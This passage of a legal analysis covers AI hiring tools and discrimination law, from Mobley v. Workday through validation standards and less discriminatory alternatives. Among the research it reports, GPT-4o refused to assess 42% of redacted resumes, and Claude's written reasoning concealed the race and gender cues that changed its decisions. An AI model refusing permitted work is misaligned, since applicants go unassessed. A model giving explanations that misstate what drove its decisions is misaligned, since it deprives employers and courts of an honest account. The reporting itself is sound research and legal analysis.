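*Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in San Francisco, involves these problems together. Workday sells software that employers use to collect and assess job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through it and that every employer rejected him. He sued in February 2023, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). His resume listed a 1995 degree from Morehouse, a historically Black men's college. Even with his name removed, that line would suggest his race, sex and approximate age.

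Mobley first had to explain why he was suing Workday, a software company that would not have been his employer. According to Proskauer, the court dismissed his complaint in January 2024 because he had not shown that Workday was an employment agency, and he then argued that it was an agent of the employers. That April, the EEOC filed a brief arguing that Workday could be liable, according to Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers' Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024).

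Before the next hearing, Judge Rita Lin asked whether anyone would be liable if a vendor knowingly sold a tool that screened out graduates of historically Black colleges, as quoted by Epstein Becker Green. Workday's lawyer acknowledged that an employer could be sued for intentional discrimination only if it knew about the filter. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Lin concluded that nobody would be liable for such a tool unless agents could be. She reasoned that employers had allegedly handed Workday a traditional part of hiring, rejecting candidates or moving them forward, and that it made no difference that software did the work. She contrasted Workday with the maker of a spreadsheet that an employer uses to sort people by birth date, who takes no part in the decision. By that logic, a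 company that sells only a redaction filter resembles the spreadsheet maker, while one that redacts resumes and then ranks them is in Workday's position.

Lin also let the disparate-impact claim proceed, on evidence that would not be enough at trial. To show a disparity, Mobley relied on his record of no successes in more than 100 applications. To show causation, he relied on the number of rejections and their timing, including one that arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Workday objected that its tools varied between customers, so there was no specific practice to challenge, but Lin found that Mobley had plausibly alleged a common component. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because knowing about an effect is not the same as intending it, but said Mobley could ask to restore them if he found evidence of intent.

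In May 2025 Lin allowed the age claim to go ahead as a collective action, which people with similar claims can choose to join. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 and over who applied through Workday since September 2020 and whom its AI did not recommend after it "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" their applications. Workday argued that employers choose whether to switch the features on, and that applicants differ in qualifications. Lin answered that the alleged policy was the AI system itself, and that its overall effect on older people was a single question for the whole group, even if some employers' results showed no gap. To join, applicants did not have to show that they were qualified, only that the system had denied them an equal chance to compete. The standard at that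 stage was lenient, and Workday could still show later that its AI did not work as one system. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* notes that the order came about three weeks after President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the disparate-impact theory. Private plaintiffs could still use it.

Workday then argued that the age statute lets employees, but not job applicants, bring disparate-impact claims. The Seventh and Eleventh Circuits, the appeals courts based in Chicago and Atlanta, had both held this. HR Dive (2026) reported that Lin disagreed on 6 March 2026, relying partly on the EEOC's longstanding reading of the statute. She later refused to let Workday take the question straight to the Ninth Circuit, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* page. For now, an older applicant can bring this kind of claim in her court but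 not in Chicago or Atlanta, whether or not the employer redacts resumes.

The March ruling also dismissed the disability claim of a cancer survivor with asthma because the complaint did not explain how the software could have disadvantaged her. The plaintiffs' new version alleged that hiring tools can detect employment gaps, medical leave and patterns consistent with treatment, and Lin let the claim proceed on 22 June 2026. Workday had objected only that the plaintiffs lacked permission to add the theory, as a lawyer points out in Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, so the judge did not have to decide whether a career gap is an adequate proxy for illness. In the same ruling, she allowed claims under California law because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part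 And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*.

The plaintiffs have had more trouble getting data. Maatman and colleagues report that on 29 May 2026 a magistrate judge, Laurel Beeler, refused to make Workday hand over its bias tests. She held that attorney-client privilege applied because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice, and Workday had not submitted the results to a regulator. Workday had publicly mentioned that it tests for bias, but she ruled that this did not waive the privilege. A vendor can therefore advertise its testing and keep the results secret, provided that its lawyers run the tests for legal purposes. This gives companies less reason to avoid audits, since plaintiffs are less likely to see the findings, but it doesn't help applicants learn the pass rates.

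Beeler also refused to order Workday to produce its customers' applicant records. Workday's contracts let it release them under a court order, but she held that this did not give it control of the data. The plaintiffs had subpoenaed other companies, and some had told them to ask Workday. She did order Workday to produce the workforce reports it files with the government about its own staff, since it uses the same tools in its hiring. The dispute over names did not matter because the plaintiffs admitted they didn't need them. They need each applicant's group and result to calculate an impact ratio.

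By November 2026 more than 15,000 people had joined the age collective, and the plaintiffs had also asked to bring class actions over race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed the request and asked Lin to break up the collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that Workday argued that there was no evidence its AI had scored the overwhelming majority of those who had joined, and that the plaintiffs' expert had not analysed age because the data contained no ages. In 2025 Lin had suggested using graduation years or work history to identify older applicants. This would miss some of them, since Workday had already pointed out that some plaintiffs left signs of their age off their applications. It would miss more if employers also deleted graduation dates.

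Workday disputes causation by pointing out that the plaintiffs described the same rejections and unanswered applications from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. If older applicants do equally badly where the AI is off, the AI may not be the cause. But individual stories of rejection can't settle that, because most applicants for most jobs are turned down. A better test would compare older and younger applicants' pass rates with the feature on and with it off, but the plaintiffs have struggled to get the ages and results this requires.

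Workday says its recruiting tools are not trained to use or identify race, age or disability. That is a good defence against claims of intentional discrimination, but those claims are already out of the case. On 9 March 2027, Judge Lin will hear arguments on whether the remaining claims can proceed as group actions. No court has yet decided whether the software passes older, Black or disabled applicants at a lower rate than others.

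## Whether the remaining criteria are job-related

Once a plaintiff has shown that a screen has an adverse impact, the employer has to justify the criteria the model still uses to favour applicants, such as a certificate, an unbroken work history or a sport. Removing names from resumes does not justify those criteria. Employers usually justify them through validation, which means gathering evidence that a selection procedure measures or predicts job performance.

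### Albemarle Paper v. Moody

A validation study does not by itself show that a test is job-related. In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (U.S. Supreme Court, 1975), a paper mill required applicants for its skilled jobs to pass two general ability tests, one of them the Wonderlic test from *Griggs*. Four months before trial, the company hired an industrial psychologist to validate the tests. He spent half a day at the plant and left its officials to run the study. They compared the scores of 105 employees, only four of them Black, with two supervisors' rankings of the same people.

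The trial court accepted the study, but the Supreme Court found four defects. The test scores matched the supervisors' rankings in some jobs but not others, and nobody had analysed what skills each job needed, so a match in one job did not show that the tests were valid for another. The supervisors ranked employees by who "did a better job", with no definition of better. Most of the employees worked near the top of their departments, although the company used the tests on people starting in lower jobs. Nearly all of them were experienced and white, unlike many of the applicants. The Court added that judges should closely examine a study that an interested party runs just before trial.

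An employer that uses AI screening could easily repeat all four mistakes. It might rely on a vendor's study of software engineers to screen hospital clerks, or compare the model's scores with annual reviews in which managers give an "overall rating". Its longest-serving staff may also differ greatly from its current applicants.

### Three kinds of validation

The *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), issued by the EEOC and other federal agencies, set out what a sound validation study needs. The Justice Department now attacks these rules, but courts have relied on the EEOC's validation standards since *Albemarle*. An employer can choose among three validation methods.

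Criterion-related validation uses data to show that scores on a selection procedure correlate with important elements of job performance. For a language model, the employer would take the resumes that current staff submitted when they applied, run them through the same redaction filter, prompt and model it uses on applicants, and compare the scores with those employees' outcomes on the job. It would normally start with a job analysis, a review of what the work involves, to decide which outcomes matter. It can skip a full analysis for some outcomes, including production rate, error rate and length of service, if it can show that they are important to the job.

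The correlation should generally be strong enough that chance would produce it no more than one time in 20. This standard is much easier for large employers to meet. With 100 employees, the correlation has to be about 0.2, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. With 10,000 employees, about 0.02 is enough, though such a correlation accounts for only 0.04% of the variation in performance. Under the Guidelines, agencies look closely at a study with a large sample and a low correlation if the procedure has a large adverse impact.

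The employer also knows only how the people it hired performed. If it has always hired the top scorers, it can't tell whether the low scorers would have done worse. It could partly solve this by scoring the old resumes of people it hired before it adopted the screen.

Content validation shows that a selection procedure is a representative sample of the job, as a typing test is for a typist. The Guidelines do not allow it for procedures that claim to measure traits such as intelligence, judgment or leadership, which probably rules it out for a prompt that asks for "the best fit" or "leadership potential". Scherer and colleagues conclude that only the criterion-related method is realistic for algorithmic tools, but they were writing mainly about tools that learn from past employees' records. If an employer instead uses a prompted model that only checks for a nursing licence and two years on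 a ward, it could justify each written requirement by its resemblance to the work. It would also have to show that the model applies those requirements and little else.

In construct validation, the employer must show that the procedure measures an underlying characteristic, such as conscientiousness, and that the characteristic matters in the job. This normally requires criterion-related studies as well.

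Whichever method the employer chooses, evidence that justifies a pass mark may not justify a ranking. An employer that ranks 1,000 applicants and interviews the top 50 needs evidence that a higher score means better work. Showing that the model can spot plainly unqualified people is not enough. A vendor's reputation, advertising and testimonials do not count as evidence. An employer can rely on another company's study if the jobs involve substantially the same work, and the study should examine fairness to each major group in the labour market.

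A validation study has no fixed expiry date, but it no longer describes the employer's current screen if the vendor replaces the underlying model or a recruiter rewrites the prompt. A sensible precaution is to keep a set of past resumes and rescore them after every change. If the scores and rankings barely move, the employer has a good argument that the study still applies.

An employer can carry out a criterion-related study without knowing why a model gives the scores it does, since, as Brookings points out, the Guidelines do not require the employer to find a cause for a correlation or understand it. Brookings also describes the requirement to show a correlation as a near tautology for machine learning, because developers build such models to predict an outcome. That is true of a tool trained on an employer's performance records, but not of a general-purpose model working from a prompt,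 which nobody has fitted to the employer's outcomes.

A model can also be accurate overall but inaccurate for a minority group. In Brookings' example, a model that is always right about 95% of the workforce and always wrong about a 5% minority is 95% accurate.

### Evidence that language models can pick the better resume

Castleman and colleagues built pairs of resumes in which one candidate was better qualified by construction. They started from 186 real job advertisements and had language models write a resume that met exactly the required qualifications. They then removed one, two or three of those, or added the same number of preferred ones. Nine models had to choose the better candidate and could decline to choose. The researchers also tested pairs with equal qualifications, where the right answer was to decline. These are the results for six of the models:

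| Model | Correct, one qualification apart | Correct, three apart | Correct, real resumes | Equal pairs called equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87–0.93 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| GPT-5 | 0.83–0.90 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.82–0.88 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.50–0.59 | 0.86–0.97 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.44–0.50 | 0.76–0.88 | 0.43 | 0.96 |
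| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64–0.67 | 0.73–0.81 | 0.66 | 0.18 |

The ranges reflect results for two sets of resumes, one written by Claude and one by Gemini. The real resumes came from an online forum, and their column averages results for pairs that differ by one, two and three qualifications. The last column is for software engineering jobs. Most errors were refusals to choose, but Llama 3.1 8B usually erred by picking the worse candidate.

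An employer could not use these figures as its validation study, even though the stronger models did well and their successors may do better. Castleman and colleagues call their measure "criterion validity", but it shows whether a model can follow a job advertisement, not how anyone performed in the job. An advertisement can ask for things the job doesn't need. Earlier studies compared models with human ratings or past hiring decisions, which, as Castleman and colleagues note, may be wrong or biased.

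A model can also recognise competence and still be swayed by presentation. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) reworked resumes without changing what the candidate could do. The best language model tested, the same small Llama 3.1 8B, scored 0.781 for ranking candidates of known quality. Two keyword-matching methods ranked candidates less accurately but changed their decisions in only 4% and 5% of cases, far less often than the language models. Larger models may change their decisions less often. The Guidelines call for employers to score applicants under standardised conditions, which is hard to reconcile with a score that depends on the layout of the resume.

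### How necessary a criterion has to be

Even a valid criterion may not be necessary, and courts disagree about how necessary a criterion must be. In *Griggs*, the Supreme Court required a manifest relationship to the job. In *Dothard*, which concerned height and weight requirements for prison guards, it said a practice must be "necessary to safe and efficient job performance". When Congress amended the law in 1991, it adopted the standard from these earlier cases without defining it.

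In *Lanning v. Southeastern Pennsylvania Transportation Authority* (1999), the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, chose a strict reading and held that a cut-off with a disparate impact must measure the minimum qualifications for doing the job successfully. Philadelphia's transit authority, SEPTA, wanted fitter police officers, so it required applicants to run 1.5 miles in 12 minutes. In the two years at issue, 6.7% of women and 55.6% of men passed, an impact ratio of 0.12. SEPTA's experts found that officers with greater aerobic capacity made more arrests. The judges replied that this proved only that "more is better", which could justify almost any pass mark. Because of a clerical error, SEPTA had once hired a woman who failed the run, and she was repeatedly nominated for awards such as Officer of the Year.

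After the case went back for more evidence, the Third Circuit ruled for SEPTA in *Lanning v. Southeastern Pennsylvania Transportation Authority* (2002). Two of the three judges relied on a study of 12 job standards, in which people who passed the run had success rates of 70% to 90% and people who failed had rates of 5% to 20%. They read "minimum qualifications" to mean that someone is likely to be able to do the job, not that they have some slight chance of doing it.

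In *El v. Southeastern Pennsylvania Transportation Authority* (2007), the Third Circuit ruled for the transit agency, SEPTA, despite reservations about its hiring ban, because the plaintiff had offered nothing to rebut its experts. A SEPTA contractor had hired Douglas El to drive vans for disabled passengers, then dismissed him on discovering a 40-year-old murder conviction from a gang fight when he was 15. SEPTA's rules barred anyone who had ever been convicted of a violent crime, and El argued that the ban fell harder on Black and Hispanic applicants. The court said that an employer needs some empirical proof of business necessity, not just common sense, though its policy need not fit the job perfectly. A rejected applicant who challenges an AI screen will also need an expert, who will need access to the employer's data.

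Other courts have been less exacting or less clear. In 1993 two appeals courts ruled on beard bans, which hurt Black men because they more often have a skin condition that makes shaving painful. The Eleventh Circuit let Atlanta ban beards for firefighters, who need a tight seal on their breathing masks, because the rule was demonstrably necessary to an important goal. The Eighth Circuit rejected a pizza company's ban, which the company had defended by citing customers' preferences. The Third Circuit remarked that neither court had analysed the standard in much depth. In a suit over the police fitness test in Erie, Pennsylvania, the U.S. District Court (2005) ruled against the city on two grounds. The city had not shown that push-ups or sit-ups predicted performance, or that its pass mark matched the minimum needed for the job.

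*Lanning* is hard to apply to a ranking. If 300 qualified people apply and the employer can interview only 50, the fiftieth-best score is not a minimum qualification. The employer could argue that *Lanning* covers fixed pass marks on entrance exams, and that *Griggs* lets it prefer better-qualified people. The Guidelines partly support this, since they allow a higher cut-off when an employer ranks people by a properly validated procedure, although the degree of adverse impact still counts. The argument is weak without proof that higher scores mean better work.

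### A coding certificate and a career gap

Suppose a redacted resume lists a Python programming certificate, and the model gives it extra points. The certificate is evidence that the applicant can write Python, but it may be less common among women, or among older programmers who learned on the job. If the job is writing Python, the defence is strong, because under the Guidelines it depends on whether the skills taught in the training resemble those the job requires. The defence is weaker if a new employee could learn the necessary Python in a few days, or if most of the company's successful programmers have no certificate. If the vacancy is for an office manager, there is hardly any defence. An employer that uses one general prompt for every vacancy may be rewarding the certificate in all of them.

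A career gap is harder to justify as a criterion. An employer might think it predicts rusty skills or an early resignation, but gaps also correlate with illness and with sex, since women more often stop work to care for children. Content validation can't support this criterion, because being out of work is not a sample of any job. The employer could compare the performance and length of service of staff with and without gaps, but if it has been rejecting people with gaps, it will have few to study. After *El*, the common-sense view that gaps are a bad sign would not be enough in the Third Circuit.

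An employer worried that an employment gap has weakened an applicant's skills can test those skills. In *Dothard*, the Supreme Court rejected height and weight requirements as stand-ins for strength and noted that Alabama could have tested strength directly. Screening out applicants with gaps is easier to defend where competence depends on recent practice, as it does for pilots, but then the employer should ask for recent flying hours instead.

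### Lacrosse, and proxies that do predict performance

In 2018 the news site Quartz reported an employment lawyer's account of an audit of a resume-screening tool. The lawyer, Mark Girouard, had a client who was considering the tool. The audit found that the tool treated being named Jared and having played high school lacrosse as the best signs of a good employee. The client decided against using it. Anonymising the resumes would have removed the name but left lacrosse as a criterion.

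It is easy to laugh at lacrosse, but it might predict something. Brookings suggests that people with experience of team sports may do better in teams, while noting that lacrosse players in America tend to be affluent white men. Suppose a company with 4,000 salespeople checks:

| Sport in high school | Salespeople | Met their sales target |
|---|---|---|
| Lacrosse | 400 | 280 (70%) |
| Another team sport | 900 | 630 (70%) |
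| No team sport | 2,700 | 1,530 (57%) |

Lacrosse players met their targets 70% of the time and everyone else 60% of the time. In a workforce this large, that difference would almost never arise by luck, so lacrosse passes the Guidelines' basic statistical test. But the correlation is only about 0.06, and people who played other team sports did just as well. A model that rewards only lacrosse credits just 400 of the 1,300 people with the useful experience. If the employer wants teamwork, a court following *Dothard* would expect it to measure that directly.

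The outcome data may also be flawed. Sales figures depend partly on managers' decisions about who gets the best territories. Performance reviews are even more subjective, and Brookings warns that a model can accurately predict reviews that are discriminatory.

The hardest case is one where sound figures show that lacrosse players outsell everybody, including other athletes, perhaps because many customers played lacrosse and like to buy from people similar to themselves. Since the Guidelines do not require an explanation for the correlation, an employer with a good study might satisfy a lenient court. The pizza company's defeat suggests that a stricter court would not let customers' preferences justify the exclusion. The employer would also struggle under *Lanning*, because plenty of people who never played lacrosse sell well enough.

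The employer's burden would depend on what the plaintiff challenges. If the plaintiff challenges the model's whole score, the employer has to validate only that score and need not defend its use of lacrosse separately. If the plaintiff can show that lacrosse alone causes the disparity, the employer has to justify using it. An employer may therefore prefer to argue that nobody can separate the parts of its model, although the same argument helps the plaintiff meet the duty to identify a particular practice. A plaintiff who loses on validity can still propose a less discriminatory alternative.

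### Age

The Uniform Guidelines do not cover age or disability, and an employer's defence is different for each. In an age case, the employer has to show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, but doesn't have to show business necessity.

In *Smith v. City of Jackson*, a Mississippi city gave proportionally larger raises to police officers with less than five years' service, most of whom were under 40. Older officers sued and lost. The Supreme Court accepted that the city wanted to match what nearby forces paid junior officers, and did not ask whether it could have done so in a way that was better for older officers. In *Meacham v. Knolls Atomic Power Laboratory* (2008), a federal contractor laid off 31 salaried employees, 30 of them aged 40 or over, after managers had scored staff on performance, flexibility and critical skills. The Supreme Court held that the employer had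 to prove that these factors were reasonable.

A preference for applicants with under ten years' experience might fail a Title VII challenge but survive an age challenge, if the employer can point to a junior salary. A preference for recent graduates is riskier because graduation year closely tracks age. A court might treat it as intentional use of age, which is a different and more serious claim. Deleting graduation dates removes that problem, but the model may still score applicants lower for a long list of past jobs. The employer then has to identify the reasonable factor that lowered older applicants' scores, which it can't do if nobody knows why the model scored them lower. Under a 2012 EEOC regulation, it also matters how accurately the employer defined and applied the factor and whether it assessed the harm to older workers, so an employer that never checked for that harm is in a weaker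 position.

### Disability

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) is stricter. Scherer and colleagues explain that it forbids hiring criteria that tend to exclude a disabled person, or a group of disabled people, unless the employer shows that the criteria are job-related and consistent with business necessity. Because excluding one person is enough, a rejected applicant does not need to compare selection rates. The employer must also consider whether a reasonable accommodation, meaning an adjustment for that person, would have let them do the job.

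Suppose an applicant has a 14-month employment gap because of cancer treatment, and the model lowers her score for it. If she is otherwise qualified and can show that she lost the interview because of the gap, the employer has to justify counting it against her, however few other disabled applicants it affected. In 2022 guidance that it has since taken down, the EEOC gave a similar example of a chatbot that rejected everyone with a significant gap in employment. One of the plaintiffs in *Mobley* is pursuing a claim of this kind.

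Redaction can make her position worse. Software that deletes health information would remove the line explaining that she was ill and has recovered, and leave 14 unexplained months. Deleting all the dates would hide the gap, but it would also hide how long she had held each job. She could ask for a person to read her full application as an accommodation, but only if she knew that the gap was counting against her.

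## Less discriminatory alternatives and the limits on using them

An employer that proves its screen is job-related can still lose if the plaintiff shows that another practice would have met the employer's needs with less disparate impact. That practice might be redacting resumes or, if the employer already does so, another method.

In the earlier example of 1,000 applicants, redaction raised the impact ratio from 0.60 to 0.75. A plaintiff suing over the unredacted screen could propose redaction as an alternative, since it is inexpensive and removes nothing the employer needs to judge ability. This argument works only if names were lowering the selection rate of the plaintiff's group, which is not true of many recent models. The plaintiff therefore needs results from the employer's own tool, with and without names.

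### What counts as an alternative

Title VII refers courts to the law on alternatives as it stood the day before *Wards Cove*. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) note in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that the law was already unclear then. In *Watson*, Justice O'Connor had written that an alternative must be equally effective and that its cost matters, but only three other justices agreed. A majority adopted her wording in *Wards Cove*, and Congress then overrode that decision. Black and colleagues infer that an alternative need not perform identically to the employer's existing practice and may cost the employer something.

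Lower courts have often been stricter, requiring an "equally effective" or "equally valid" alternative, while the EEOC asked only for a comparably effective one in its 2023 guidance. The Justice Department took the strict view in its 2026 opinion, as Knappenberger (2026) reported in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*.

Whether an alternative must be "equally" or "comparably" effective could decide a case. Suppose an employer's scores have a correlation of 0.20 with job performance, while a plaintiff's alternative has a correlation of 0.19 and raises the impact ratio from 0.75 to 0.90. The alternative is comparably effective, but a literal-minded judge could say it is not equally effective. A study of a few hundred employees would be too small to distinguish the two correlations, so a sensible court would treat them as equal.

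Courts reject speculative alternatives, so the plaintiff needs evidence that the proposed one would narrow the gap. Courts have also rejected expensive alternatives, especially when the benefit was doubtful. But in *Robinson v. Lorillard Corp.* (1971), the Fourth Circuit held that avoiding some extra administrative expense does not justify an otherwise unlawful practice. Redaction software and a rewritten prompt are both cheap by that standard.

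The employer must also have "refused" the alternative, which suggests that it had a chance to adopt it. A rejected applicant rarely knows what tool the employer used, so the first proposal will usually come during the lawsuit. An employer that then adopts it can argue that it never refused. The statute does not specify when the refusal has to happen. Better evidence of refusal would come from the tool's development. Black and colleagues argue that if a company tested a version with less impact and shelved it, that could show the company knew of an alternative and turned it down. Plaintiffs would first have to obtain the tests, which the *Mobley* plaintiffs failed to do.

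Black and colleagues argue that employers should have to search for alternatives themselves, since they have the data and are already comparing versions of the tool. Some authority supports this. *Lorillard* required the employer to show that no acceptable alternative existed, and in *EEOC v. Dial Corp.* (2006) the Eighth Circuit again treated alternatives as part of the employer's burden. The Uniform Guidelines also call for a reasonable search during validation, though the EEOC may soon withdraw them. But the 1991 Act expressly requires the plaintiff to demonstrate the alternative. Courts could still reason that a screen is not "necessary" if an equally good one with less impact was easy to find, but an employer's duty to search is not yet established.

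### Changing the criteria or cutting the resume

The simplest alternative to prompting a model for the "best fit" is to give it a short list of requirements from a job analysis, such as a nursing licence and two years on a ward. The model then checks only whether the resume meets each requirement.

In the example, a penalty for career gaps caused the whole difference between the groups. If the tool dropped the penalty and still passed 252 people, about 25% of each group would pass and the impact ratio would be 1. The employer would have to pay for the job analysis and would lose any information that career gaps provide about performance, though they may provide none. Real disparities seldom have a single cause, and a listed requirement can itself have a disparate impact. No one seems to have published a measurement of how far structured prompts narrow disparities among real applicants.

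An employer can also delete whole sections, such as hobbies and volunteering. In the Singapore study, cutting the section that carried the cultural cues would have eliminated the 6.5-point gap in win rates. In real resumes, such cues are less confined to one section. Parasurama and Sedoc found that removing hobbies barely helped to hide gender, but that they could delete much of the gendered wording with little loss in screening performance. Deleting sections can also remove useful evidence, since languages may be a translator's best qualification and volunteering a youth worker's.

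### Telling the model to ignore group cues

Telling a model to ignore names and gender costs an employer almost nothing and deletes no information from the resume. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tested whether this works in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*. They converted 60 real American resumes into the standard Japanese format and gave each one 12 male and 12 female first names, with the same surname throughout. Five models scored every version from 1 to 10 for two jobs under three conditions: with the name visible, with an added instruction to disregard name and gender completely, and with the name replaced by a placeholder.

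With the name visible, women scored 0.162 points higher than men with the same resume. With the instruction, the gap was 0.137 points, a reduction too small to distinguish from chance. Llama 3.3 70B, the only model with no clear gap at first, had a significant one after the instruction. The study tested only one wording, so another might work better.

Replacing the name removed nearly the whole gap. This was inevitable, because the male and female versions differed only in the name and were identical once redacted. The result doesn't show that redaction would remove a gap caused by hobbies or wording. Identical redacted prompts got different scores about 17% of the time, even at the setting meant to make the models repeatable, so some of the differences between redacted applicants are noise.

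Redaction also led GPT-4o to refuse to assess 42% of the resumes with the placeholder, apparently because of its safety filter, and Hoffstedde and colleagues had to leave the model out of the comparison. An employer could probably fix this with a different placeholder, but only if it noticed the refusals. If its software recorded a refusal as a failed application, the employer would reject applicants without assessing them.

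In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks found that anti-bias instructions also fail when prompts include realistic details about the employer. They tried four instructions, from a brief legal reminder to a detailed statement of fairness principles. In a simplified test, the instructions brought race and gender gaps in interview rates close to zero. When the researchers added details a real employer would include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page, gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, always in favour of Black and female candidates. With Meta's details, three leading commercial models had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. Removing the diversity language from Meta's description made little difference.

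Asking the models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt limited them to accepting the top 10% of candidates. In 63 cases where changing the race or gender cue flipped Claude 4 Sonnet's decision, its reasoning never mentioned either one. An employer therefore can't prove that a model followed its instruction by showing a court the model's explanations. It would have to run a counterfactual test with the exact prompt it uses, and repeat the test whenever the prompt changes.

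### Searching among equally accurate tools

Two screening tools can be equally accurate but make mistakes about different people, which computer scientists call model multiplicity. If one tool makes more of its mistakes on a particular group, switching to the other could reduce the disparity without losing accuracy. They call the tool with the smaller disparity a less discriminatory algorithm.

To find one, a developer trains many versions, discards the inaccurate ones and picks the version with the smallest gap in selection rates. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) tried this in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* on data about income and credit, not hiring. They trained 10,000 versions of each type of model, changing only the sample of training data or the random starting point. They then drew up to 100 at a time, chose the one with the smallest gap on one set of data,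 and measured it on a different set. On the income data, where the model had to predict who earned over $50,000, the average results were:

| Type of model | What varied | Change in selection gap (percentage points) | Change in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Training sample | −4.5 | −0.011 (not significant) |
| Logistic regression | Training sample | −1.7 | −0.019 |
| Random forest | Training sample | −1.0 | +0.012 |
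| Random forest | Random starting point | −0.6 | +0.013 |

Usefulness is the share of suitable people the model selects, minus a penalty for selecting unsuitable ones. The gap fell most for the decision tree, with no clear loss of usefulness. The random forest became slightly fairer and slightly more useful. Nothing changed significantly on the credit data, which were much smaller and had little disparity at the start. These results are good evidence that a model can sometimes be made fairer without becoming less useful, but weak evidence that the improvements are large.

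An employer may object that any reduction in disparity must cost accuracy. Laufer and colleagues proved that this is true only of extremely accurate tools. Take the pool of 600 people from group A and 400 from group B, and suppose that 180 from A (30%) and 80 from B (20%) would do the job well. A perfect tool picks exactly those 260 people, has a usefulness of 1, and leaves a 10-point gap. The cheapest way to close the gap is to pass 40 more people from group B who would do badly. Counting a wrongly passed share as heavily as a missed one, this lowers usefulness by 40 ÷ 740, or 0.054:

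1 − 40/740 = 0.946

So for any tool with a usefulness of 0.946 or less, some rule is at least as useful and has no gap. If the employer can pass only 260 people, it would have to replace 24 people from A with 24 from B to close the gap, and the threshold falls to about 0.875. A screen that passes half of the suitable applicants and a fifth of the unsuitable ones has a usefulness of 0.3, far below both thresholds.

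The proof doesn't show how to build the better tool. Laufer and colleagues also show that finding the least discriminatory one can be computationally intractable, although a developer with full information can get close to it efficiently.

A plaintiff's proposed alternative can look better than it is. An expert can write a rule that memorises which past employees did well and selects the same share of each group among the actual applicants. That rule would beat the employer's tool on both accuracy and equal selection rates, but it couldn't predict how new applicants would perform. Laufer and colleagues therefore argue that courts should ask how an alternative is reasonably likely to perform on new people. They also warn against punishing firms for every version they rejected. In their random forest tests, the version that looked fairest during the search was the fairest on new data only about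 a third of the time. A rejected version that looked fairer is therefore weaker evidence that the employer refused a less discriminatory alternative, unless its advantage was large and clear during development.

Upstart, an American lender that uses machine learning, disagreed with an independent monitor about whether less discriminatory alternatives to its model were "equally effective". Upstart had agreed to let the monitor examine the model, and the monitor found that Black applicants had significantly lower approval rates than white ones. According to Black and colleagues, the monitor tried every subset of the model's inputs, adjusted its settings, and found several alternatives with less disparity. It treated them as equally good because their performance fell within the margin of uncertainty around Upstart's own figure. Upstart replied that they would make its model unacceptably less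 accurate and declined to adopt the approach. It then changed its model before the monitor could recommend an alternative. The monitor's work took most of two years even with Upstart's cooperation, so a rejected job applicant would have a harder time showing that an equally effective alternative exists.

The monitor's method suits resumes well because redacting a field is much like removing an input from a credit model. A resume with eight sections has 256 possible combinations of sections to keep or delete. An employer could run past applications through all of them and compare the impact ratios, but it would need performance records to tell which versions are equally good. Without those records, it also couldn't show that its own version is better, though the plaintiff has the burden of proof at this step.

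### Editing how the model represents race and gender

Redaction takes group cues out of the text. Karvonen and Marks instead changed what the model does with them. As a language model reads, it represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers fed a model synthetic examples that differed in race or gender, averaged the activations for each group, and took the difference between the averages, scaled by how much each number normally varies. That gives a direction, u, along which the two groups differ. They also computed the midpoint between the groups along it, b. While the model reads a real resume, the method changes each activation v to:

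v − (v·u − b)u

The term v·u measures how far the activation lies along the direction. If it averages 4 for one group and 2 for the other, the method sets it to 3 for everyone and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. The model then processes every resume as if its author were halfway between the groups.

In realistic tests on four open models, editing the models cut gaps of up to 11 points to below 2.5, and usually below 1. It also worked when the applicant's college was the only clue to their race. The edited models scored lower on a general knowledge exam, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 for Gemma 2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma 3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma 3 12B. No one measured whether they were also worse at choosing employees.

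Employers that use a commercial model through an outside service usually can't edit its activations, so this option is mainly for vendors and companies that run open models. Karvonen and Marks tested only for differences between Black and White candidates and between male and female candidates. The edit also doesn't address criteria such as career gaps, which can exclude more women than men even if the model doesn't represent sex.

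Removing bias from the screening model could even create a disparate impact. Suppose 28% of White applicants and 25% of Black applicants pass, an impact ratio of 0.89, and bias in favour of Black applicants accounts for five percentage points of their pass rate. Removing the bias lowers their pass rate to 20% and the ratio to 0.71. Leaving it in place would invite a disparate-treatment claim from White applicants. The employer's best course is to remove it and then look at which criteria produce the remaining gap.

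### Ricci v. DeStefano

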